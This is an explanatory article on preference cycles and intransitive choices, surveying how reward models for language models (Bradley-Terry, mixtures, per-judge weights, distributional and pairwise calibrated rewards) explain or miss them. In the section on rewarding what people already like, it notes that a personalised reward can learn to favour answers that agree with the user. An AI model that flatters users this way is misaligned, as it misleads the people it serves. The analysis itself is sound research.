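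Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students, whom they did not select in advance, and three sets of five gambles. Two of the 54 tests showed a significant violation, both from the same student. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 54 tests would produce two or three violations by chance. They also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled the choices of many people, and four violated the inequalities significantly.

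Their results also show that the share of cyclic triples is a poor guide to whether a mixture of rankings can explain a judge's choices. One student's choices over one set of gambles contained 49 cyclic triples out of 200 and satisfied every inequality, while another student's contained 29 and violated the inequalities significantly. A mixture can generate many cyclic triples if the judge's ranking changes from one choice to the next. In the three-group example, drawing a new ranking for each comparison would produce a cycle in (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3 of triples, more than the 25% expected from coin flips, even though every choice follows a ranking.

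The lack of significant violations is only moderately strong evidence. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of a triple's sum is about 0.18 near the limit, so a single triple would need a sum of roughly 2.3 to exceed the limit significantly. In simulations by Regenwetter and colleagues, the test detected 76.6% of 1,000 randomly chosen sets of rates outside the limits. But many random sets lie far outside, and the test would detect a person just beyond the limit much less often.

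Later analyses of the same eight participants reached different counts, depending on the condition and the statistical method.

| Analysis of Tversky's eight participants | Condition tested | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | No majority cycle | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne, 1985, with a corrected test | No majority cycle | 1 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, with a newer test | No majority cycle | 3 |
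| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014, Bayesian | No majority cycle | 6 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | Triangle inequality | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014, Bayesian | Triangle inequality | 3 |

The Bayesian analyses compare each condition with a model that permits any choice rates, and count a violation when the evidence against the condition is strong. Ranyard and colleagues report that, by this standard, about a quarter of the participants in the replications they review violated the triangle inequality. This fraction is not an estimate for people in general, since at least one of these studies also selected its participants. But chance is unlikely to explain it, and a hidden mixture of rankings with fixed probabilities explains these participants' choices poorly.

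Researchers also dispute whether the original pattern recurs. According to *Risky decision making*, three later attempts did not reproduce it, but Ranyard and colleagues cite five other studies in which some participants' majority choices formed cycles.

### Rates within the limit do not prove consistency

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agrees that the evidence for cyclic preferences is weak, but argues that pooled rates are not enough to determine whether they exist. He imagines a person who makes all three comparisons in each of 100 rounds. The table shows two of his examples.

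| Choices in a round | Consistent person | Cyclic person |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 33 | 0 |
| B > C > A | 34 | 0 |
| C > A > B | 33 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| Rate of A over B | 66% | 66% |
| Rate of B over C | 67% | 66% |
| Rate of C over A | 67% | 66% |

The cyclic person never follows a ranking, but the two opposite cycles partly cancel, so the sum is 1.98, which satisfies the triangle inequality. The rates are almost identical to those of the person who follows a ranking in every round. Only the choices within each round distinguish the two people, and a preference dataset doesn't record these if each judge sees only one pair from a prompt.

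Birnbaum also doubts the statistical test's assumption that every choice is an independent draw. Regenwetter and colleagues separated related choices with filler questions to make this assumption plausible. Birnbaum thinks it more likely that a person keeps the same preferences throughout a round and makes occasional mistakes. His alternative, the true-and-error model, estimates how often people make mistakes from cases in which someone answers the same question differently within one round.

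The choice between these assumptions can reverse the conclusion. In an invented set of 200 rounds, the three rates sum to 1.8, which comfortably satisfies the triangle inequality, but 71 rounds contain the same cycle. Independent draws would produce about 55 such rounds, and a test rejects independence. A true-and-error model in which 66% of the rounds reflect a cyclic preference fits the data almost perfectly, while the best version without cycles fits badly.

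Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, defend the independence assumption. They argue that Birnbaum's later tests of it have unknown false-alarm rates and produce results that do not replicate within the same participant. Other data support real cycles. Butler (2023), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, writes that Birnbaum applied the true-and-error method to an experiment that Butler and Pogrebna published in 2018, and that the results generally supported the cycles they had reported.

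Regenwetter and colleagues therefore show only that changing rankings could have produced most of the data. Nobody recorded what might have changed from one choice to the next.

### A condition that can explain anything

The triangle inequality holds only if the hidden condition has the same distribution for every pair. Suppose group 1 in the three-group example compares only A with B, group 2 only B with C, and group 3 only C with A. All judges follow their own rankings, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 100% of the vote, so the sum is 3. Any developer who assigns different annotators to different pairs can get this result. Assigning annotators at random prevents it. The within-judge test still applies if the developer knows who judged which pairs.

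The comparison itself may also change the condition. A factual error in one response draws attention to accuracy, and a large difference in length draws attention to brevity. If the condition can shift with each pair, a conditioned model can fit any preference rates, so no observed choices could contradict it. For example, one could explain why 90% of judges prefer A to B by saying that 90% of them had a condition in mind that favours A, and then make a different assumption about the next pair.

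A reward model has the same freedom when the developer computes z from both responses. The difference r(A, z) − r(B, z) can then take any value for each pair, so the model is effectively a pairwise preference model. It also loses the main advantage of a score, because z cannot be computed when a language model writes only one response.

Even a mixture with fixed probabilities is very flexible. Five responses have 120 possible rankings, which gives the mixture 119 adjustable weights to fit only ten pairwise rates. When one mixture fits, many others usually do too, so it would be a mistake to treat the groups in any one of them as real people or real values.

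A condition explains a cycle only if there is evidence for it besides the cycle itself. The adviser's timetable meets this standard because it exists independently of her choices, so the student can write down the weekday before each offer and check whether she picks B over A on Wednesdays. If he shuffled the weekdays among the recorded choices and the explanation fitted just as well, the weekday would explain nothing. Her own reasons, given afterwards, would be weaker evidence, since people can invent a reason for any choice.

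When nobody recorded the condition behind each choice, a conditional explanation can still be tested by how well it predicts new choices. *Multiple latent orderings* fits a mixture of at most five components to four fifths of the 1,225 pairs in each set of 50 items, then predicts choices on the remaining pairs. In most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry score. An explanation invented separately for each pair could not do this, because it implies nothing about a new pair. The researchers concede, however, that they have no independent evidence of what the components represent, and that correlated errors could look like several orderings.

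The table sets out which cycles each design permits and which observations would count against it.

| Design | Cycles in pooled choices | Cycles within one condition | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | None | Not applicable | Any reliable cycle |
| Several scores with fixed weights | None | Not applicable | Any reliable cycle |
| Recorded condition, same mix for every pair | Three rates adding up to at most 2 | None | A reliable cycle within one condition |
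| Recorded condition, different mix for different pairs | Any | None | A reliable cycle within one condition |
| Hidden condition, same mix for every pair | Three rates adding up to at most 2, with further limits from six responses | None, but nobody can check | A sum reliably above 2, or poor predictions for new pairs |
| Hidden condition, free to change with every pair | Any | None, but nobody can check | None |
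| Pairwise preference model | Any | Any | Poor predictions, but no cycle |

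## Does knowing who judged remove the cycles?

Developers can record who made each choice before any cycle appears, so the judge's identity is not a condition invented afterward to explain the cycle. It is still uncertain how much judges really disagree with one another, and whether a model can learn a person's ranking from the few choices that person makes.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined two datasets in which three to five annotators judged each pair of responses. Leaving aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In the samples of these disputes that the researchers read, length played a part in about 40%, while errors in a response played a part in 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other. Reward models trained on these data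 still predicted a clear winner for disputed pairs, much as they did for undisputed ones.

### One set of weights per judge

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give a simple version of the usual design. A neural network reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a short list of numbers φ(x, y), the features, which are the same for every judge. Each judge h has a list of weights w_h of the same length, and the reward is the sum of the features multiplied by the weights:

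r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

The only addition to the training data is a label showing which judge made each choice. Training then adjusts the network and each judge's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The network learns the features from these labeled choices, so nobody has to specify them and judges don't have to explain their preferences.

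When a new judge arrives, the developer freezes the network and fits only that judge's weights. The fit is a logistic regression, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, on the difference between the two responses' features. The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck at a solution worse than the best one.

Two features are enough to separate the three groups in the earlier example.

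| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Feature 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for group 1, weights (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward for group 2, weights (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for group 3, weights (−1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The last three rows give the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. If all the weights are five times larger, each group follows its ranking in more than 99% of comparisons. Averaging over the groups then reproduces the cycle, with a 66% majority for each pair.

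A newcomer who picks B over A must belong to group 2. One who picks A over B belongs to group 1 or 3, and their choice between B and C shows which. The newcomer doesn't have to see these three responses, because choices on any other prompt where the same features matter also reveal the weights.

The allowed weights limit which cycles the model can explain. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same design but requires each judge's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. With two features, every judge then lies on a line between two rewards, and the preference between any two responses can switch only once along that line. The three groups cannot fit on this line because whichever group is in the middle disagrees with both of the others about some pair, so the preference for that pair would have to switch twice. LoRe needs a third feature to represent this cycle.

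### How much accuracy the judge's identity adds

The design has two forerunners from 2024. Variational preference learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, uses a second network to compress a judge's past choices into a code, which the reward model takes as an extra input. PAL, by Chen and colleagues, gives each judge an ideal point, which is a weighted mix of a few shared prototypes. One version of PAL scores a response by its distance from that point.

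Two successors change how a new judge's weights are estimated. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each judge by a probability distribution that narrows as choices accumulate. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for starting weights that give good predictions after a single correction based on a new judge's few choices.

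All three teams tested their models on PRISM, whose participants are real people. In the LoRe experiments, 643 participants supplied the training data and another 643 served as the new judges, with about four comparisons each to estimate their weights. The table gives accuracy on the new judges' remaining choices.

| Model | Lee and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Bose and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
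| Shared reward | 60.2% | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 58.8% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 60.8% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 59.7% | 63.1% | 71.0% |
| The team's own 2026 model | 61.6% | 64.9% | – |

Bose and colleagues report that LoRe scores ten points higher than a shared reward, but in both later papers it scores slightly lower. Researchers usually tune their own models more carefully than their rivals', which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the newer models gain only 1.4 and 0.7 points in their own developers' tests. Cai and colleagues reach 65.2% by building on a newer pretrained reward model, but they list no shared reward built on that same model.

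The gains are more consistent when judges supply more choices. In the TL;DR dataset, annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts, and 40 of them made enough choices to be useful here. Bose and colleagues, who developed LoRe, and Cai and colleagues trained on 20 of these people and used 50 comparisons from each of the other 20 to estimate their weights. With 100 comparisons from each judge used in training, LoRe beat the shared reward on new judges by 6.2 points in Bose and colleagues' test, 0.8 in Cai and colleagues' and 2.0 in Lee and colleagues'.

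Results look better with simulated judges. In PersonalLLM, each simulated user scores responses with a weighted blend of ten existing reward models. For 1,000 new users with very diverse tastes and nine comparisons each, Bose and colleagues report 93.3% for LoRe, against 86.4% for a shared reward. On the same kind of users, Lee and colleagues report 95.1% for their model, against 90.5% for a shared reward. These users fit the design perfectly because their rewards are weighted sums.

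Barreto and colleagues also simulated their judges. They defined 13 properties of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and each simulated user liked or disliked each property, which gives 8,192 possible users. After ten comparisons, their model predicted about 70% of the choices of 500 new users. Every possible user has an opposite who disagrees on every pair, so if likes and dislikes are equally likely, a shared reward cannot predict more than 50% of choices on average across the population. The experiment shows that the method works when tastes differ enormously, but it is little evidence of how much they differ in practice.

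In a more informative control, Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model without judge labels, then adapted only its final layer to each new user. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged. It seems that the judges' identities have to be available while the model learns its features, because features that predict the average choice may omit whatever people disagree about.

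In a second experiment, existing reward models served as the judges, eight on one dataset and ten on the other, with 50 comparisons from each new judge. The conditioned model matched or beat the shared reward in most cases. The researchers had first removed every pair on which fewer than three judges disagreed with the majority, so this test also favoured conditioning.

### Why accuracy is only indirect evidence about cycles

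In their main results, none of these teams reports the number of cycles before and after conditioning. They report accuracy, and sometimes how well the reward picks the best of several responses. Higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that conditioning explains cycles, because accuracy can rise even when there are no cycles to explain. Suppose 60% of judges rank A over B over C and the other 40% hold the reverse ranking. Knowing the judge raises the best possible accuracy from 60% to 100%, although the majority preferences had no cycle to begin with.

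PRISM has almost no cycles to remove. Ratings can form a cycle only when they are pooled across people, and few responses in PRISM have more than one rater because participants held their own conversations. Any gain from a conditioned model there comes from predicting individual tastes better. Researchers could count cycles directly in PersonalLLM, where every simulated user can score the same eight responses to a prompt, but those cycles would reflect the ten reward models behind those users more than they would reflect people.

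A real test would have the same people make all three comparisons in each triple, and count the cycles in the pooled majorities and in each person's choices. But for a fixed total number of comparisons, the error bound in Barreto and colleagues' theory is lowest when every comparison comes from a different judge. Data collected that way cannot show whether any one person's choices form a cycle.

A reward model's accuracy can rise without the model learning the judge's preferences. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that receive a person's earlier choices in the prompt. Adding this history raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. The researchers then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels throughout the history, so that it described someone with the opposite taste. About 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed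 the same. The researchers suspect that the models rely on other clues, such as what the person had asked about.

A model with freely fitted weights would pass the label-reversal test automatically, because swapping all the labels changes the sign of the best-fitting weights and reverses every prediction. Wang and colleagues propose a method with a similar property, in which each past choice adjusts some of the network's parameters to favour the chosen response over the rejected one. They report accuracy up to 5.85 points above the best existing methods. Developers who want to claim that they have learned each judge's ranking should report a label-reversal test as well as accuracy.

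### Too few choices, or changeable ones

Four choices reveal very little about a person. If judges err on a fifth of their choices, which is roughly how often annotators disagreed with the verified labels in the Skywork data, four choices carry at most 1.1 bits of information. Identifying which of three equally common groups a person belongs to takes 1.6 bits, so it is unsurprising that Cai and colleagues found no noticeable benefit from using more than two base rewards.

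The usual solution is to borrow information from other people. Cai and colleagues do this with starting weights, and Lee and colleagues do it with shared distributions. Lee and colleagues' lead over PAL on PRISM is largest, at 1.9 points, when a new judge has made just one comparison. *PerSPL* (2026) goes further by having the model label a large pool of additional responses for each user. It reports the highest average accuracy among eight methods on four benchmarks, including one with real users of Chatbot Arena. But borrowing helps most with people who resemble the others, because a model cannot infer an unusual taste from choices that never involved it.

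Collecting more choices from a judge will not help if the judge has no stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues, who documented contradictory ratings in PRISM, argue that developers should establish whether judges have stable preferences before personalising anything. They would discard or downweight answers that don't reflect a preference. Where judges differ only in how they understand "helpful", the researchers would rewrite the question instead of fitting a separate reward to each interpretation.

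A judge's preferences can also change for good reasons. The adviser's ranking of meeting places depended on the weekday, so a model given only her name would assign all three places the same score.

Lee and colleagues offer a partial remedy by making the model less confident when a judge's features conflict. They replace the Bradley-Terry probability σ(m), where m is the gap between the two rewards, with approximately

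σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)),

where s² measures how much the gap varies between features, weighted by the judge's weights. Suppose a judge weights two features equally. A leads B by 1 on both, while B leads C by 4 on the first and trails by 3.8 on the second. The formula then gives A a 73% chance against B but only 60% against C, although B has a 51% chance against C. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward cannot do. The direction of each preference still follows m, however, so a judge with a genuine cycle remains out of reach.

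Without this change, the model's accuracy on new PRISM judges falls from 61.6% to 58.1%, below that of the shared reward. Some of the model's advantage may therefore come from handling uncertain comparisons better rather than from knowing the judge.

Cai and colleagues also report 38% accuracy on the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM judges, which is worse than guessing. Chance alone could produce a figure this low, so it doesn't show that some people have no ranking to learn. If every judge's choices could be predicted with 65% accuracy and each judge had ten test comparisons, accuracy on the worst tenth would still average about 37%.

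### New users and their data

A model fitted to known judges can predict new judges' choices poorly. Lee and colleagues tested PReF, another system with the same basic design, on the most diverse PersonalLLM users. It predicted 94.4% of known users' choices but 81.1% of new users' choices, well below the 90.5% for a shared reward. To guard against this, a developer could start every user on the shared reward and switch to a personal one only when it predicts that user's choices better.

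Many users never compare responses. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could test six personalised reward models on only one of its groups of benchmarks. In the others, each prompt came from a different user, who had past texts but no labelled preferences, so there was nothing to fit the weights to. For such users, the model has to use the shared reward or estimate their preferences from other information.

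Privacy is harder to assess, because these papers barely discuss it. According to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), personalised reward models generally rely on persistent user identifiers or records of past interactions. Barreto and colleagues point out that the identifiers need not reveal who anyone is, and that a new user's weights could be fitted locally with modest computing power. Local fitting would keep the new user's choices off the developer's servers, but it does not protect the people whose choices trained the features, because training requires a record of which choices came from the same person. If those choices concern health or politics, removing names may not be enough to protect the people who made them.

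### Rewarding what people already like

A conditioned reward learns to predict choices, whether or not they are wise. If someone regularly prefers answers that agree with them, the model will learn a weight that favours agreement, and its measured accuracy will improve. A shared reward can also learn to favour agreement, but opposing opinions partly cancel in the average, which doesn't happen when each person has a separate reward.

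Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality. A developer could then fix the weights on those features for everyone and let only the other weights vary from person to person. But people disagree about these standards too. Safety was a factor in 16% of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues sampled from one of their datasets, including one over whether to describe acceptable ways of physically disciplining a pet.

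It is also hard to find out whether people would be happier with the resulting answers. Bose and colleagues note that the people in a finished dataset are no longer available to judge new responses, so researchers use language models as substitutes. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that neither trained reward models nor the better language-model judges did this reliably. Their scores correlated only weakly (about 0.3) with people's ratings of personalised answers.

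## Can hidden groups of judges be recovered when nobody recorded them?

The models in the previous section need a label identifying which judge made each choice. Without these labels, a developer knows only what share of judges preferred each response in each pair. Judges who disagree can produce the same shares as judges who agree but choose carelessly, so recovering the groups requires extra assumptions about how judges choose.

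### A spread of rewards instead of one number

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the judge's identity, the day of the week, the criterion the judge applied or random error. In their model, a response a has utility u(a, z) in hidden context z, the judge picks the response with the higher utility, and the observed preference rate is the average of these choices over z. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward follows the Borda rule for any hidden context if every pair comes up equally often.

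This ranking ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an admissions assistant whose developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users come from richer families and lose 1 point of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points, the average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user. But the grant information loses 80% of its comparisons, so training teaches the assistant to leave it out. If users had given numerical ratings instead, an ordinary least-squares regression would have recovered the average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons cannot be used to recover it.

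The Borda rule also rewards dishonest answers. In the colour example from the first section, red beat blue by 7 wins to 6, although three of the five people ranked blue first. If two of those three claimed to prefer green to red, red's total would fall to 5 and blue would win. Anyone who then inferred groups from the data would find a group that ranks blue over green over red, although nobody holds that ranking.

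As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single reward for each response with a probability distribution. The predicted preference is the chance that a draw from A's distribution exceeds a draw from B's. With bell-shaped distributions and independent draws, for example,

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where m is the average reward, s is its spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some judges love and others hate should receive a wide spread.

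The researchers tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful and honest response, and others the response that refused a harmful request. The model had no record of which instruction applied to each pair, but its scores were still more uncertain where the two goals conflicted. This is useful against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, because many of them set helpfulness against harmlessness. When the researchers penalised responses with a wide spread of possible scores, the reward model preferred jailbroken responses much less often.

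Knowing that a response is contested is enough for that purpose. Explaining a cycle requires knowing which judges prefer which responses, and the spreads omit this. Suppose each of the three groups in the original example gives its first choice 1 point, its second choice 0 and its last choice −1. Each response is ranked first by one group, second by another and last by the third, so all three have the same spread. Independent draws from identical spreads predict 50% for every comparison, the same wrong answer as a single score. Three groups with the rankings A > C > B, C > B > A and B > A > C would produce the same spreads, but their cycle runs in the opposite direction.

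Spreads with different shapes can form a weak cycle. If A's reward is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But if the three spreads are independent, the three majorities can't all exceed about 62%. A wide spread also doesn't establish that groups exist, because random error counts as hidden context too. A united population that makes many mistakes can look just like a divided one.

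### Several rankings inside one language model

A mixture model gives each hidden group a complete set of scores, which retains the missing link between responses. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young fit one to the choices of seven open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two of the four tasks ask for opinions on which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The car dilemma comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's answers to such questions. The other two tasks, which have correct answers, ask which American city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life.

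These are the models that violated strong stochastic transitivity even within a fixed wording and order. To rule out independent errors around a single ranking as the cause, the researchers computed each item's average win rate and fitted a curve on which a larger gap between two items' averages never lowers the stronger item's chance of winning. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve and found that the real choices fell further short of strong stochastic transitivity than the simulated ones did. The typical excess for each model and task, averaged over triples of items, ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The smallest excesses are weak evidence against a single ranking, because the method uses a gap in average win rate to approximate a gap in score, which is accurate only when the scores are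 close together.

Some of the violations are cycles. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete to save a male executive, the executive to save an old woman, and the old woman to save the athlete.

Ruling out a single ranking does not show that there are several. Besides correlated errors, Chawla and colleagues name comparison on several dimensions as a possible cause. A mixture of rankings would also have to satisfy the triangle inequality, which they do not report testing. The second adviser's choices in the earlier example fail both conditions, so no mixture of rankings can explain them.

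Their model has up to five components. Component k has weight π(k), a score r(A, k) for every item and a probability g(k) of guessing at random:

P(A over B) = Σ π(k) × [g(k)/2 + (1 − g(k)) × σ(r(A, k) − r(B, k))],

where the sum runs over the components. The model draws a new component for every comparison, and its prior assumptions favour putting most of the weight on a few of them. To count components, the researchers use exp(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)), which is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally.

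| Source of the choices | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
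| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The fitting algorithm converged poorly in the four cases marked with an asterisk, so those counts are unreliable. Two other counts are close to the maximum of five, so the true numbers could be higher. When the researchers generated data from their own model, they recovered a single component almost perfectly and five components less accurately. They failed to recover the components when most choices were guesses, or when there were many components with similar scores.

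Eight of the 28 model fits in the table also pose a problem for the mixture explanation. Their component count is 1.00, although the earlier test rejected a single ranking for the same models and tasks. One component with random guessing always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so it cannot produce the violations. The clearest case is OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, which has one component but an excess of 7.7 points, one of the five largest. Either something other than a mixture is responsible there, or the fitting method failed to detect the mixture.

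The human answers to the moral dilemmas split into three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, favors doctors, executives and people who obey the law over children and pregnant women. Chawla and colleagues do not interpret the third, which has the remaining 15%. These percentages are shares of comparisons, not of people, so the data could come from three groups or from people who each weigh vulnerability in some dilemmas and status in others. Gemma 4 31B has a single component, which resembles the largest human one (their rankings have a correlation of 0.68). Using that model in place of human judges would therefore miss the second component.

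Components need not represent values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B has two components, with a combined weight of 41%, that rank Denver third, close to New York, while the largest component ranks it 41st out of 50. Denver is the nineteenth-largest US city, so the model seems to have inconsistent beliefs about it rather than several points of view. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Confusion and a difference in values produce the same kind of pattern in the choices, so only the subject of the question distinguishes them.

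The mixture's advantage over a single score on held-out pairs was largest for half-lives and the moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Yet five of the seven models have more than one component on jokes, and four clearly do on city populations. There is little reason to think the additional rankings are real if they don't help predict new choices.

### Matching the split on every pair

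Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) set a more modest goal in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They look for a small set of reward functions, with weights that add up to 1, that reproduces how the judges split on each pair of responses. If 67% of judges prefer A to B, reward functions with about 67% of the weight should score A higher. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between the share of judges and the share of weight favoring a response, averaged over prompts and pairs of responses, is at most ε. In the three-group example, three equally weighted reward functions, one for each group, have zero error and reproduce the cycle.

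Halpern and colleagues prove that about 1/(4ε) reward functions are always enough to reproduce the share of judges who prefer one response to another, with a mean squared error of at most ε across pairs. Suppose we draw k judges at random and give each judge's own reward function the weight 1/k. If a share p of all judges prefers A to B, the share in the sample has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected squared error averaged over all pairs is therefore also at most 1/(4k), so at least one sample of k judges has an average error within that bound. For ε = 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points, 25 reward functions are enough, however many judges or responses there are.

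The theorem assumes that every judge follows some reward function and never has a tie, so it excludes judges whose own preferences are cyclic. A cycle of three 90% majorities exceeds the limit in the triangle inequality by 0.7, so the average squared error cannot fall below (0.7/3)² ≈ 0.054, however large the set.

The proof also relies on complete reward functions that nobody has observed. If reward functions can match the shares for m responses exactly, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 of them are enough, or four for three responses. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding such a set from the shares alone is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently when m is large. An efficient algorithm could also be used to test whether any given rates lie inside the linear ordering polytope from the earlier section.

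The researchers add one reward model at a time. They train the first on the share of judges who preferred each option and each later one on the error that remains, then recompute all the weights. They built sets of eight models this way from Llama 3 8B, using four datasets in which several judges had assessed each pair.

| Dataset | Pairs | Judges per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 people | 63% |
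| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 reward models | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 people | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 people | 84% |

On prompts outside the training data, two to four reward models had lower error than any single reward function could achieve with one vote per pair. The improvement tapered off after about six models.

This is an easy standard to beat. On a pair that splits 63 to 37, a reward function that always predicts the majority's choice has a squared error of 0.37² ≈ 0.137. Two reward functions that contradict each other on every pair would together predict 50%, for an error of 0.13² ≈ 0.017, without having learned anything about the judges. They would have the lower error on every pair with a majority below 75%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would have been a stronger baseline, because it can also predict a 63% majority.

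The trained reward models do not look much like groups of people either. On the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five models in one set all favoured cautious, neutral answers that differed in tone, emphasis and length. Halpern and colleagues do not claim to have found the real groups. They write that infinitely many mixtures of judges produce the same shares, and they accept any set that matches those shares.

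A matching set of reward functions could include extreme ones that few people would endorse. The researchers prove that a developer can remove outliers while losing only a limited amount of accuracy, but the guarantee is weak where judges disagree a lot. One version of the guarantee defines outliers as reward functions that disagree with a randomly chosen judge more than three times as often as the best reward function does, plus a margin, and it allows them up to half of the total weight. On MultiPref, even the best reward function disagrees with 37% of judgments, and three times that is more than 100%, so no reward function could count as an outlier.

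The weights may also vary with the prompt. MiCRo (2025), by Shen and colleagues, combines a mixture model with routing by context, so one ranking can get the most weight for legal questions, for example, and another for bedtime stories. If the context is only the prompt, the weights are the same for every pair of responses to that prompt, and the triangle inequality still applies.

### Different populations with identical pairwise data

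How much the shares leave open is clearest in a small example. Here are two populations, each made up of two equal groups.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the judges | A > B > C | A > C > B |
| Second half | C > B > A | B > C > A |
| A over B | 50% | 50% |
| B over C | 50% | 50% |
| A over C | 50% | 50% |
| First choice among all three | A or C | A or B |
| Everyone's second choice | B | C |

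Anonymous comparisons cannot distinguish these populations, however many are collected, because every pair splits evenly in both. A developer who wants a compromise that nobody ranks last should choose B in the first population and C in the second, but cannot tell which population the judges come from. Judges who guess at random would also produce the same data.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that developers cannot identify hidden types of judge from comparisons between two responses and need judgments over three. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) also state in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. In the example, asking each judge for the best of the three is enough, because judges in population 1 never pick B and judges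 in population 2 never pick C.

With three responses, first choices and pairwise shares together reveal the whole population. The judges who prefer A to B are those who rank A first, plus those with the ranking C > A > B. Therefore

share with C > A > B = share who prefer A to B − share who rank A first.

The same subtraction with the letters exchanged gives the share for each of the other five rankings.

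With four responses, judgments over three are no longer enough unless the developer makes further assumptions. Suppose half of one population ranks A > B > C > D and the other half ranks B > A > D > C. In a second population, half rank A > B > D > C and half rank B > A > C > D. Any three of the responses produce the same rankings in the same proportions in both populations. But the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, while in the second they prefer D to C. Only judgments that involve all four responses can reveal this difference. Halpern and colleagues likewise conclude that representing choices among larger sets would require rankings or best-of-several judgments over those sets.

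A developer can make up for the missing information with assumptions instead. Chawla and colleagues recovered several components from simulated pairwise choices because they had limited the model to five components, each with one score per item. That leaves about 250 unknown numbers to fit 1,225 preference rates. A simulation that draws its data from the fitted model cannot show whether real judges obey these limits. Occasionally the rates alone are enough to identify the groups, as they are for the three-group cycle.

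Some methods train several language models directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a single language model this way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions that infer hidden types of judges while training a language model for each type. These versions typically alternate between estimating how likely each type is to have made the recorded choices and retraining each type's model on the choices that probably belong to it. The procedure always produces a set of types, even when the data fit many other sets equally well.

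Keeping each judge's choices together under an anonymous code would often be easier. A judge who compares A with B, B with C and A with C gives either a full ranking or a cycle, without ever seeing all three responses at once. In the four-response example, one judge's answers to A against B and C against D would be enough.

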